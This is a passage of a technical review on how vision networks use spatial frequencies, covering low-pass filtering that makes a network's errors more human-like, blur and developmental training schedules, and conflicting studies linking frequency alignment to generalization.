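Feature visualization uses the same kind of gradient search to show what excites a single unit, a channel or a class. Kong and colleagues used it to illustrate their frequency measurements. Channels that preferred finer patches produced images with finer patterns. These images are easier to trust because they agree with a separate test of the same channels.

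Feature visualization searches for images that strongly activate part of a network, but the search can end in noise. In their 2017 article on the method, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described the usual ways to prevent this: penalizing high frequencies, shifting and rotating the image slightly during the search so that only patterns that survive these changes remain, or using a separate model trained on photographs to keep the image realistic. They noted that penalizing high frequencies also discourages real edges, and that when a separate model is used, it may be unclear whether a feature of the image came from that model or from the network.

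They also described a less visible constraint, searching in rescaled Fourier coordinates. The amplitude of each wave is written as c/f, where f is its frequency, and the search adjusts c instead of the pixels. The gradient with respect to c is 1/f times the gradient with respect to the amplitude, and converting the step in c back to amplitude adds another factor of 1/f. Plain gradient ascent therefore multiplies the change at each frequency by 1/f². Popular optimizers that make all steps in c about equally large remove one of the two factors. The image's amplitude then grows roughly in proportion to 1/f, as in natural images, almost regardless of the network.

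Thomas Fel and colleagues made the constraint exact in 2023 with a method called magnitude-constrained optimization. They take the average amplitude spectrum r of ImageNet photographs, keep it fixed, and search only over the phases:

φ* = argmax A(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))

where A is the response of the chosen unit and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The aim is to obtain readable images from deep modern networks, for which older methods often produce noise. Fixing the amplitudes still leaves the phases free, and phases determine most of what a picture depicts. If people can name the object in such an image, that is evidence about the unit.

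If a researcher constrains an optimized image to have photograph-like amplitudes, its spectrum is not evidence about the network, because the researcher set it. A network with random weights would produce images with the same amplitudes. The constraint can also hide a mismatch with natural images. Photograph-like amplitudes put little energy in the octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image, so the search cannot produce an image dominated by very fine patterns, even for a unit that responds best to them. A researcher could reveal such a preference by comparing the unit's responses to images found with and without the constraint, or by releasing the amplitudes after the constrained search and recording which frequencies grow.

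## Filtering a model's input to match human contrast sensitivity

Researchers can also change the image a network receives instead of the network itself. If people miss fine detail when they glimpse an image, a network that receives the image without that detail might make the same mistakes. Max Wolff, Thomas Klein and colleagues tested this idea in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (ICLR 2026). Their filters brought an existing network's errors closer to people's than any earlier model's on the same test, without retraining the network.

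### The benchmark and the Imagen puzzle

The human data come from the 17 experiments in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of noise that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. Twelve experiments distort photographs to varying degrees, for example with noise or inverted colours. The other five use sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized pictures and images that pair one object's shape with another's texture. To score a model, Wolff and colleagues average its error consistency across participants, then across distortion strengths, then across experiments.

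The most human-like errors on this benchmark previously came from Imagen, a Google system that generates pictures from written descriptions. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned Imagen into a classifier in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They added noise to a test image, had Imagen remove the noise using each of 16 descriptions such as "A bad photo of a dog", and chose the description whose result was closest to the original image. This classifier reached an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 99%.

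Jaini and colleagues suspected that training a generator to remove noise teaches it to rely on coarse structure. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier on images with similar noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. With noise in the test images too, shape bias reached 78%, but accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18.

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, a size that can hold at most 32 cycles per image along each side. This shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, so it might account for the human-like errors regardless of the training method.

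### Blurring the test images

To test this explanation, Wolff and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a non-generative vision transformer trained to match images with captions. It already had the highest error consistency of the models available to them. They either shrank each test image to 64 pixels and enlarged it again, to approximate Imagen's preprocessing, or blurred it with a Gaussian filter. The table compares the results with those for people, Imagen and ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter transformer.

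| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

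With the blur, the network matched people's average accuracy and shape bias, and its error consistency was 60% of the way to the human average. Stronger blur kept raising shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Nearly all the other networks Wolff and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. A blur of 3 pixels gave a standard ResNet-101 a shape bias of 0.8, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues obtained by retraining a ResNet-50 with noise.

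These experiments show that shrinking the input is enough to produce errors as human-like as Imagen's, but showing that it caused Imagen's would require running Imagen on larger images. Shrinking also cannot fully explain the shape bias of generators. Jaini and colleagues found a shape bias above 90% in both Stable Diffusion, tested on 512-pixel images, and Parti, tested on 256-pixel images. Their error consistencies were lower, at 0.26 and 0.23, so the shrinking explanation fits best for error consistency, the score on which Imagen stood out.

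To find the best possible filter, Wolff and colleagues assigned an adjustable weight to each of 12,544 spatial frequencies and orientations. They trained only those weights, so that the frozen network would get the same images right and wrong as people do. The learned filter kept mostly low frequencies. Its score of 0.38 is optimistic, because they trained and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They also added a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, which favours discarding any frequency the network can do without. They had chosen the 2.5-pixel blur on the benchmark too, but a single adjustable number leaves much less room for overfitting.

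### Fitting the blur to human contrast sensitivity

A stronger argument comes from a filter that Wolff and colleagues did not tune to the benchmark. They took Kelly's formula for sensitivity to moving gratings and adapted it to a picture that appears abruptly and vanishes after a time T. Such a flash contains many temporal frequencies at once, so they combined the sensitivities to all of them:

S_T(f) = [∫ S(f, f_t)² T² sinc²(πf_tT) df_t]^(1/2)

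Here f is spatial frequency, f_t is temporal frequency, S(f, f_t) is Kelly's sensitivity, and sinc(x) is sin(x)/x. For this benchmark T is 0.2 seconds. They then looked for the Gaussian filter G closest to this curve by minimizing

L = √[ ∫ f^(−β) (S_T(f) − G(f))² df / ∫ f^(−β) df ]

with S_T scaled to run from 0 to 1. The integrals run from 1/3 to 42.58 cycles per degree, the range that a 3-degree picture could show on the experiment's screen. The factor f^(−β), with β = 2, is the power spectrum of natural images, so an error counts for more at frequencies where photographs have more power. The best-fitting Gaussian had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that worked best on the benchmark.

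Wolff and colleagues also used the sensitivity curve itself as the filter. This gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best Gaussian filter. This is their best evidence, because the curve was measured in experiments with gratings, without any data from the 17 recognition tasks.

The agreement between the two widths is less impressive than it looks, because the formula gives little weight to fine detail. With β = 2, frequencies below 1 cycle per degree get 67% of the total weight, while the band people use to recognize objects (28 to 56 cycles per image) gets 1.8%. Photographs have about the same energy in each octave. Weighting octaves equally (β = 1) would give the recognition band about 14%. Wolff and colleagues report that the result is robust to the exact choice of β.

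The picture sizes also differ slightly, because the conversion to cycles per degree assumes that the 3-degree picture was 256 pixels wide, whereas the network receives pictures 224 pixels wide. A fit that assumed 224 pixels across the same 3 degrees would give a width of about 2.2 pixels.

### A conflict with the human recognition channel

The filter should leave the frequencies that people use for recognition largely intact if it reproduces human vision. The following check is the writer's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the amplitude at frequency f, in cycles per image, by

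G(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²/N²)

where N is the image's width in pixels. For σ = 2.5 and N = 224, the amplitude falls to half at 17 cycles per image, to 15% at 28 and to 2% at 39.6, the centre of the human channel that Subramanian and colleagues measured with critical band masking.

In a photograph with a power slope of 2, this blur preserves 61% of the energy between 7 and 14 cycles per image, 16% between 14 and 28, and 0.3% between 28 and 56. So the filter that makes the network's errors most human-like removes almost all the energy in the band people use, as measured by masking.

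Legge's measurements suggest that exposure time has too small an effect to be the explanation, although Subramanian and colleagues gave participants unlimited time. The measurements imply that sensitivity at 12 cycles per degree is about twice as high for a one-second grating as for one lasting 200 milliseconds. The blur, however, weakens that frequency about 24-fold in the benchmark's 3-degree pictures, where it corresponds to 36 cycles per image.

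Picture size probably matters more. When a picture spans 8 degrees, the recognition band lies near the spatial frequency where human sensitivity peaks, but in the benchmark's 3-degree pictures it lies well above that frequency. Even if the channel's centre moved to about 29 cycles per image in the smaller pictures, as the rule for letters suggests, the blur would leave only 13% of the amplitude at that frequency.

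The method may contribute too, since masking and filtering give different results even in people. The low contrast of Subramanian and colleagues' photographs could also change which frequencies are useful.

The contrast sensitivity function may also be the wrong filter for photographs. It describes the faintest gratings a person can detect, but much of the detail in a normal photograph is well above that threshold. Multiplying the amplitudes by relative sensitivity assumes that someone who needs ten times more contrast to detect a fine grating also sees a strong, sharp edge at a tenth of its contrast, which is not necessarily true.

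### Accuracy against consistency

Blurring cost OpenCLIP six percentage points of accuracy. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since high accuracy limits error consistency. Wolff and colleagues calculated how good a model could be on both scores at once. Let p be the model's accuracy, q a person's accuracy, and r the share of images that both get right. Error consistency can then be written as

κ = 2(r − pq)/(p + q − 2pq)

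For a fixed accuracy p, the denominator is constant and κ depends only on r. The best model at that accuracy is therefore right on the images the most people got right, with some extra weighting for differences between participants. Wolff and colleagues did this for every possible accuracy in each of 46 conditions and combined the results into a curve. ChatGPT found the algebra for this step, and they checked it.

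The curve peaks at an error consistency of 0.674. This is well above the 0.43 between people, because a model can make the mistakes that people share without making their individual ones. If two people each misjudge two of eight images, and only one of those images is the same, their error consistency is 0.33. A model that misjudges only the shared image has an error consistency of 0.60 with each of them.

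The formula suggests that the blur moved the network's mistakes towards images that people find hard, rather than just lowering its accuracy to the human level. The term r − pq measures how far the model and people succeed on the same images. In a rough calculation that treats the benchmark as a single pool of images, the blur raises this term from 0.053 to 0.075. If accuracy had dropped to 0.72 without any change in the term, κ would have fallen to 0.26. High-pass filters also lowered accuracy, but they gave low error consistency.

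*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how models group visual elements, also shows that a model can be accurate without making human-like errors. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its successes on individual items correlated with human accuracy at only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Small differences in error consistency are unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed the 17 experiments by resampling the data 10,000 times, and every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The order of the learned filter (0.38), the Gaussian (0.37) and the sensitivity curve (0.365) is therefore uncertain, but the rise from 0.28 is much larger than the differences between the filters. On the newer and harsher *LAION-C* images, error consistency between models and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45, so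 the gap between them is not limited to the older benchmark.

Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether blurring makes the network's activity more like the brain's, because Brain-Score, the standard platform for that comparison, rescales images in a way that conflicts with their filter. They also did not test longer exposures, at which people make fewer, more random mistakes and start to move their eyes.

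### Training on blurred images

Other researchers blur the training images and test the network on sharp ones. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on ImageNet images blurred by 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels in equal proportions. They report that the 8-pixel blur halves amplitude at about 6 cycles per image, close to the 5.2 that the formula for G gives.

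The blur-trained networks preferred lower spatial frequencies and predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1 better than networks trained on clear images. They classified images by shape rather than texture just over 60% of the time and were more accurate under 14 of 19 kinds of image corruption, but not under fog, snow or low contrast. Their error consistency with people also improved, but Wolff and colleagues note that it stayed well below 0.2, lower than OpenCLIP's score on unfiltered images.

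Jang and Tong also tried a milder schedule based on how often objects are out of focus in daily life. About 69% of the training images were clear, and only 0.2% had the strongest blur (5 pixels). This schedule raised shape bias only slightly.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) are more sceptical in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained AlexNet, a small convolutional network, on the 16 everyday categories and blurred half of the images by 4 pixels. The network recognized blurred objects about as well as people did, but it did no better than an ordinary network on pictures with alternate tiles greyed out, which people can recognize from the overall arrangement of parts. In another experiment, one category appeared only in sharp images during training, while the others appeared both sharp and blurred. The network recognized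 19% of the blurred images in that category, compared with 78% in the others. Blur training gave it some general tolerance to blur, but most of what it learned was specific to the categories it had seen blurred.

#### From blurred to sharp

Infants' eyesight is poor at first and improves over several years, so some researchers start training networks on blurred images and gradually sharpen them. The networks tend to lose their tolerance of blur once the images become sharp. Yoshihara and colleagues found almost no lasting benefit from such a schedule. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), performance on blurred images fell sharply after the change to sharp ones, so the method keeps mixing in blurred images from earlier stages. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* (Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck, 2021) reported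 more success, with accuracy on low-pass images rising from 0% to 32%. On ordinary images, however, the internal representations of its coarse-to-fine networks did not differ from those of a standard network.

*FastDINOv2* (2025) reports that a network trained on low frequencies first can end up relying more on high frequencies. Its network was more robust to changes that mostly affect low frequencies, such as fog and altered brightness, though another comparison in the paper points to a low-frequency bias. The order of training alone therefore does not determine which frequencies a network will use.

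The largest gains in shape bias come from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They simulated the development of vision from birth to age 25, including sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity. For contrast, they split each image into its component waves and deleted every wave whose power fell below a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated age increased. A ResNet-50 trained with the full simulation had a shape bias of 0.85, against 0.34 for a standard one.

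Lu and colleagues then trained networks on each change separately. Improving sharpness alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, and improving contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73. They concluded that contrast matters more than blur, but their contrast step is also partly a low-pass filter. Power in photographs falls steeply with spatial frequency, so a threshold on power removes mostly fine detail and keeps only the strongest fine edges. The experiment shows that this kind of filtering works better than a Gaussian blur, but it does not cleanly separate contrast from spatial frequency.

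Showing the stages in random order gave a lower shape bias than showing them in order of age, so the order mattered as well as the mixture of images. Higher shape bias usually came with somewhat lower accuracy. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the most accurate network reached 65% with a shape bias of 0.70. A network with a shape bias of 0.83 was about 4 points less accurate than a standard network, which reached 63%.

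*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies similar stages to networks that learn from videos without labels and also finds greater robustness to image corruption.

### Seeing alike or losing the same information

Tests on sharp images are better evidence of what a network has learned than tests on blurred ones. Lu and colleagues' network classified images by shape even though texture was available. When Wolff and colleagues blurred OpenCLIP's input, they removed much of the texture, so the shape bias of 0.96 shows how the network behaves when it has little besides shape to use. The weights were unchanged, so the network would again score 0.60 on sharp images.

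Wolff and colleagues consider this a fairer comparison because, in their view, the eye and the early stages of vision filter the image before it reaches the cortex, and the blur gives the network a similar input. A person looking at a small picture for a fifth of a second misses detail that a network normally receives. Some of the difference in errors between people and networks therefore reflects human eyesight rather than how networks recognize objects.

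A network with matched input may still process it differently from people. Even with the blur, OpenCLIP's error consistency is 0.37, while a perfect imitator could reach 0.674. Critical band masking is a sharper test. If the strongest masking noise, with a standard deviation of 0.16, is spread evenly over the waves between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the blur would reduce it to about 0.007, a third of the weakest level that Subramanian and colleagues used. Noise that makes people fail would then hardly affect the blurred network. Its mistakes on the 17 experiments would resemble people's, even though its recognition channel would be quite different.

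Changing the picture's size would test the eyesight explanation. Human contrast sensitivity is fixed in cycles per degree, so doubling the picture's width from 3 to 6 degrees should halve the best blur from 2.5 pixels to about 1.25. If the best blur stayed at 2.5 pixels, the benefit would depend more on how the network handles fine detail than on what the human eye can resolve.

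## Whether frequency alignment predicts generalization across models

Blurring a network's input can make its errors more like people's without changing the network. A broader claim is that networks using spatial frequencies as people do should generalize better to unfamiliar images. Researchers test this by measuring frequency use and generalization in many networks and correlating the two. The correlation is positive in some studies and negative in others, and its sign sometimes differs between groups of networks in the same study.

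### Where the hypothesis came from

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into frequencies above and below 12 cycles per image. They show eight pictures that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly from the high frequencies alone, which people can barely see, but mislabelled from the low frequencies, which look almost like the originals. They proposed that fine patterns correlate with the labels, so networks learn them and behave in ways that puzzle people.

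From this they derived a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly but changes its answer when the high frequencies are filtered out. If an attacker may alter the photograph by more than the distance between it and the filtered copy, the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that photograph. The argument does not cover attackers limited to smaller changes.

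Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained one network on only the low frequencies of images and another on only the high frequencies, then tested both on ordinary pictures. The low-frequency network reached 75% accuracy, while the high-frequency network reached 10%, which is chance. The test was unfair to the high-frequency network because its training images had no low frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) filtered both the training and the test images. Its ImageNet networks scored above 50% on severely high-pass filtered pictures that looked nearly blank to people.

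Yin and colleagues then examined which kinds of image corruption a network handles better when its use of frequencies changes. They compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially.

| Corruption | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 69% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |
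| Contrast change | 82% | 57% | 77% |

To explain the pattern, they measured how much of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies. If C(X) is the corrupted version of image X and H is a high-pass filter, the share is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Noise and adversarial training both made networks less sensitive to high frequencies. This shift towards low frequencies improved robustness most on corruptions with a large share of high-frequency content, but reduced it on those with a small share, such as fog.

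The spectrum of a corruption did not always predict how training would affect accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, although it had become more robust to low-frequency waves. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images are concentrated at low frequencies. The noise also lacked the spatial structure of real fog. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, did better than either kind of training, averaging 86% accuracy on corrupted images compared with 77% for the standard network.

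These results concern accuracy on shifted images, and neither study compared networks with people on the same pictures.

### Channel width in 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues had human data and correlated each network's recognition channel with its shape bias and adversarial robustness. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and each additional octave of width was associated with a shape bias about 0.22 lower. Width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. People fit the trend, with the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias. Among 76 networks, three random predictors would explain about 4% of the variance, so chance does not account for this relationship. It supports a link between frequency alignment and human-compatible generalization, in the sense of ignoring misleading textures as people do.

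The channel properties predicted robustness less consistently. Across all 76 networks, only peak sensitivity correlated significantly with robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in robustness, but the more robust networks had wider channels, and stronger adversarial training moved networks further from the human width. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust, but they leave open whether the relationship is causal.

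The 66% comes from at most ten ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training strength. On average, three random predictors would explain a third of the variance among ten points. Training strength also drives both quantities. The fixed 50% threshold can exaggerate the channel width of strongly trained networks.

Shao and colleagues found a correlation that favours the human band. They compared ten networks, seven of them trained to resemble recordings from different areas of the human visual system, with an ordinary one. The more an attack's energy shifted into the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image, the more robust the network was (rank correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, −0.67 for the octave from 7 to 14, and −0.81 for the octave from 56 to 112. The four correlations are not independent, because the shares add up to 100% and a fall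 in the top octave forces a rise elsewhere. However, training networks to rely on the human band did not make them robust.

### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that differences in architecture had produced some of the earlier correlations, so they used 48 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet without extra data. Of these, 15 were trained adversarially, 12 with various image augmentations, 10 with improved training recipes and three on stylized images. Six learned without labels by comparing versions of images, one had random frozen filters and one was the standard network.

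They measured four kinds of generalization and averaged the accuracies within each.

- **Ordinary images:** ImageNet's own test photographs, a newer set collected in the same way, and the originals with corrected labels.
- **Robustness:** two sets of corrupted photographs and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks find hard.
- **Concepts:** cartoons, paintings and toys, hand-drawn sketches, and stylized photographs.
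- **Adversarial attacks:** projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a limit of 0.5/255 per pixel.

They computed Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of measures. To test each correlation, they shuffled the networks' scores many times and counted how often the shuffled scores gave a stronger one. They accepted correlations for which this happened less than 5% of the time.

| Frequency measure | Ordinary images | Robustness | Concepts | Adversarial attacks |
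|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency bias | none | none | none | higher is better |
| High-frequency bias | higher is better | higher is better | higher is better | lower is better |
| Channel width | narrower is better | narrower is better | weak | wider is better |
| Channel centre | none | none | none | none |

Gavrikov and Keuper found that a model's reliance on coarse structure, which seems human-like, predicted little except adversarial robustness. A slight bias toward high frequencies, or fine detail, was associated with better results on everything else, but the gains flattened or reversed as the bias grew. They conclude that some use of fine detail is reasonable, but they do not recommend relying on it.

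Shape bias fell as accuracy on ordinary images rose. One of the most accurate networks scored 80% on ImageNet with a shape bias of 0.17, while a network trained only on stylized pictures scored 60% with a shape bias of 0.81. Among adversarially trained networks, concept and attack scores were best at a shape bias of around 0.5 and worse on either side, a pattern that a rank correlation can miss entirely. Low-frequency bias and shape bias correlated with each other (0.66), but neither predicts generalization as a whole.

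Ordinary ImageNet accuracy did better than any of these measures. Its average correlation with the other benchmarks, leaving out stylized pictures and attacks, was 0.79. Any frequency measure that tracks ordinary accuracy will therefore also seem to predict accuracy on shifted images. A partial correlation removes this effect. If x is the frequency measure, y is accuracy on shifted images and z is ordinary accuracy, then

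r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose x correlates at 0.5 with y and at 0.6 with z. Given the observed correlation of 0.79 between y and z, the partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is only 0.05.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies sampled different networks. In Subramanian and colleagues' collection, the networks with high shape bias were mainly transformers and large convolutional networks, some with far more training data. The relationship with channel width may therefore reflect differences in architecture or data. Fixing the architecture removes that possibility but leaves open whether the relationship holds between architectures.

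Subramanian and colleagues also used a much stronger attack, allowing changes about 50 times as large as Gavrikov and Keuper did. They suspected that most networks had so little robustness under their attack that the scores bunched together at the bottom, leaving little variation to explain. A weaker attack spreads out the scores of ordinary networks.

Gavrikov and Keuper also changed the masking test by using more photographs and normalizing each network's accuracy. Without normalization, their fit gave every adversarially trained network a width of 11,295 octaves. When they repeated the original 16-category test, they found no reasonable correlation except among adversarially trained networks.

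Gavrikov and Keuper's paper is inconsistent about the effect of normalization. The text places the adversarially trained networks among those with the narrowest channels, but the table of measurements lists them at 5.67 to 10.46 octaves, against 3.71 to 6.35 for the others. By the table's numbers, adversarial training still goes with wider channels after normalization, as in the earlier finding. The test also remains coarse, since at least 12 of the 48 networks have the same width, 4.74 octaves.

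Gavrikov and Keuper concede that they can neither prove nor reject a causal effect among their adversarially trained networks, because these networks are nearly identical apart from the attack used in training. They also concede that the 50% threshold is arbitrary in both versions of the masking test, and that the benefit of high frequencies might come from quirks that the benchmarks share. They add that a bias that fails to predict generalization by itself might still help in combination with others.

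### How pooling distorts a correlation

Adversarially trained networks form a cluster of their own, and a correlation computed across two clusters mixes the relationship inside each with the distance between them. Take two groups of equal size in which two measures have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of w. If the group averages differ by d on both measures, the pooled correlation is

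r = (w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

If the two measures are uncorrelated inside each group (w = 0) and d = 4, the pooled correlation is 0.8. If the group that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other, the d²/4 term in the numerator becomes negative. With d still at 4, a correlation of 0.5 inside both groups then gives a pooled correlation of −0.7.

Gavrikov and Keuper's tables contain a real example. The following correlations are not in their paper but were calculated from the values it lists for low-frequency bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C, one of the sets of corrupted photographs.

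| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard network and 12 with augmentation | 0.67 |
| 15 with adversarial training | −0.74 |
| All 28 together | −0.01 |

Augmentations that made a network less dependent on fine detail also tended to make it more robust to corruption. Stronger adversarial training also reduced dependence on fine detail, but it lowered overall accuracy so much that scores on corrupted images fell too. Frequency use goes with opposite results under these two kinds of training, so the pooled figure of about zero does not mean that it is irrelevant.

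The same effect probably inflates the apparent benefit of high-frequency bias. That bias is 0.00 in 13 of the 15 adversarially trained networks, and this group also contains the lowest accuracies on ordinary images. Part of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between this group and the other networks. The permutation test does not correct for this, because it treats all 48 networks as interchangeable even though 15 of them are graded versions of one training recipe.

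Pooling across architectures can reverse a result too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, used the standard images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Among networks with the same architecture but different training, those that preferred texture had higher ImageNet accuracy, but among networks with the same training and different architectures, those that preferred shape were more accurate.

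Kim and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the test itself. People agreed poorly about the textures in these pictures, scoring 0.29 where 1 is perfect agreement. Shape bias also ignores the images a network fails to recognize, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They built a replacement with separate images for shape and texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all thousand categories. On this test, sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both rose with ImageNet accuracy, and adversarial training no longer significantly changed the preference for shape. If they are right, some of the variance in shape bias that channel width explains reflects weak recognition of texture instead of good recognition of shape.

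### Larger and multimodal models

Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the hypothesis in *VFA*, using more than 1,200 networks, including many versions of CLIP. They measured each network's channel width with the masking procedure of Subramanian and colleagues, and its average accuracy on the 17 sets of distribution-shifted images from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate (r = −0.4, or 16% of the variance), while shape bias was a weaker predictor (r = 0.13, or 2%).

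Width also fell as networks grew. By extending the trend, Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues estimated that a network would need about 31 billion parameters to reach the human width of one octave. But one of the networks they tested, a version of the BEiT-V2 transformer with roughly 300 million parameters, has a width of 0.83 octaves. In their case studies, width, accuracy and shape bias are only loosely related.

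| Observer | Channel width (octaves) | Accuracy on shifted images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Original ViT-L/16 | 3.51 | 72% | 0.54 |
| BEiT ViT-L/16 | 2.56 | 49% | 0.44 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16, fewer training categories | 2.11 | 73% | 0.54 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16, more training categories | 0.83 | 76% | 0.56 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.89 | 69% | 0.57 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, tuned on ImageNet | 3.75 | 72% | 0.47 |

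BEiT has a narrower channel than the original transformer but is far less accurate on shifted images. Tuning OpenCLIP on ImageNet widened its channel and raised its accuracy. The BEiT-V2 network with the narrowest channel generalizes in a human-compatible way if judged by accuracy, which is slightly above people's, but not if judged by shape bias, which is far from theirs.

Model size, training data and the number of categories all vary with width in this collection, so the correlation cannot separate their effects. The masking test also measures accuracy on distorted pictures, and 12 of the 17 test sets consist of distorted pictures, so a network that is better at handling noise will do well on both. The fixed 50% threshold adds to this overlap because it favours accurate networks.

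In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) accounted for overall accuracy by looking for effective robustness, meaning accuracy on images from a shifted distribution beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Of their 66 ImageNet models, 33 were blends of CLIP before and after further training on ImageNet. To measure sensitivity to an image's spectrum, they gradually changed one photograph's amplitudes into another's while keeping its phases, so the object stayed recognizable. They recorded how soon each model's answer changed and how much its predictions fluctuated along the way.

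These measures explained the effective robustness of the CLIP blends better than ordinary accuracy did, but no measure was consistently the best predictor, or even consistently a strong one. The results depended on the spectrum of the shift. In experiments on CIFAR-10 networks with many connections removed, ordinary accuracy often predicted accuracy under low-frequency changes such as altered brightness, but not under pixelation or noise. With one method of removing connections, networks with higher ordinary accuracy could even do worse on high-frequency corruptions. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that a given frequency preference helps with some shifts and hurts with others.

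Two more recent comparisons involve large models but bear less directly on generalization. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP and DINOv2 networks preferred shape on their new test, and that both shape and texture sensitivity rose with ImageNet accuracy, which is measured on ordinary photographs. They list only three networks from each family. Cai and colleagues scored foundation models against human contrast detection and did not test recognition of shifted images. For brightness gratings of different spatial frequencies, comparing the raw pictures without any network gave a rank correlation of 0.47 with human detection, while a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, scored 0.34. A large model's agreement with people is therefore informative only if it exceeds this fairly high baseline.

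### When a useful frequency is a shortcut

Networks may benefit from fine detail because many test sets preserve the textures of the training photographs. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognize a category. They divided the spectrum into patches, kept random sets of 60% of them, and measured how well the network classified the filtered images. They then split the best sets into smaller patches and repeated the search. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained. They counted a category as having a shortcut if the network recognized enough of its pictures from those frequencies alone.

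Both convolutional networks and transformers had learned such shortcuts, most of which corresponded to textures. The shortcuts helped on shifted images that kept textures but hurt on artistic renditions and sketches. A high score on the first kind of test can therefore come from the same texture cues that fail on the second, where people do well.

Shortcuts cannot fully explain Gavrikov and Keuper's result, because high-frequency bias was also associated with better accuracy on renditions and sketches. Gavrikov and Keuper considered this explanation themselves, but thought it unlikely that so many different datasets would contain the same shortcuts.

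Low frequencies can be shortcuts as well. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks where texture determines the right answer. Models based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, although higher frequencies predicted the answer better, and the low-frequency cues failed on shifted data. The study included pretrained vision and vision-language models. Large models could reduce the problem, but they required a lot of computation and were sometimes much less accurate than small models trained from scratch without the shortcuts. In such tasks, a preference for coarse structure is a weakness, even if it resembles human vision on photographs of animals and vehicles.

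### The missing comparison with human errors

None of these correlations uses error consistency with people. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues tested their networks on images for which human responses exist, but reported only accuracy and shape bias. The evidence that frequency use affects error consistency comes from changing the input to individual networks, as in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

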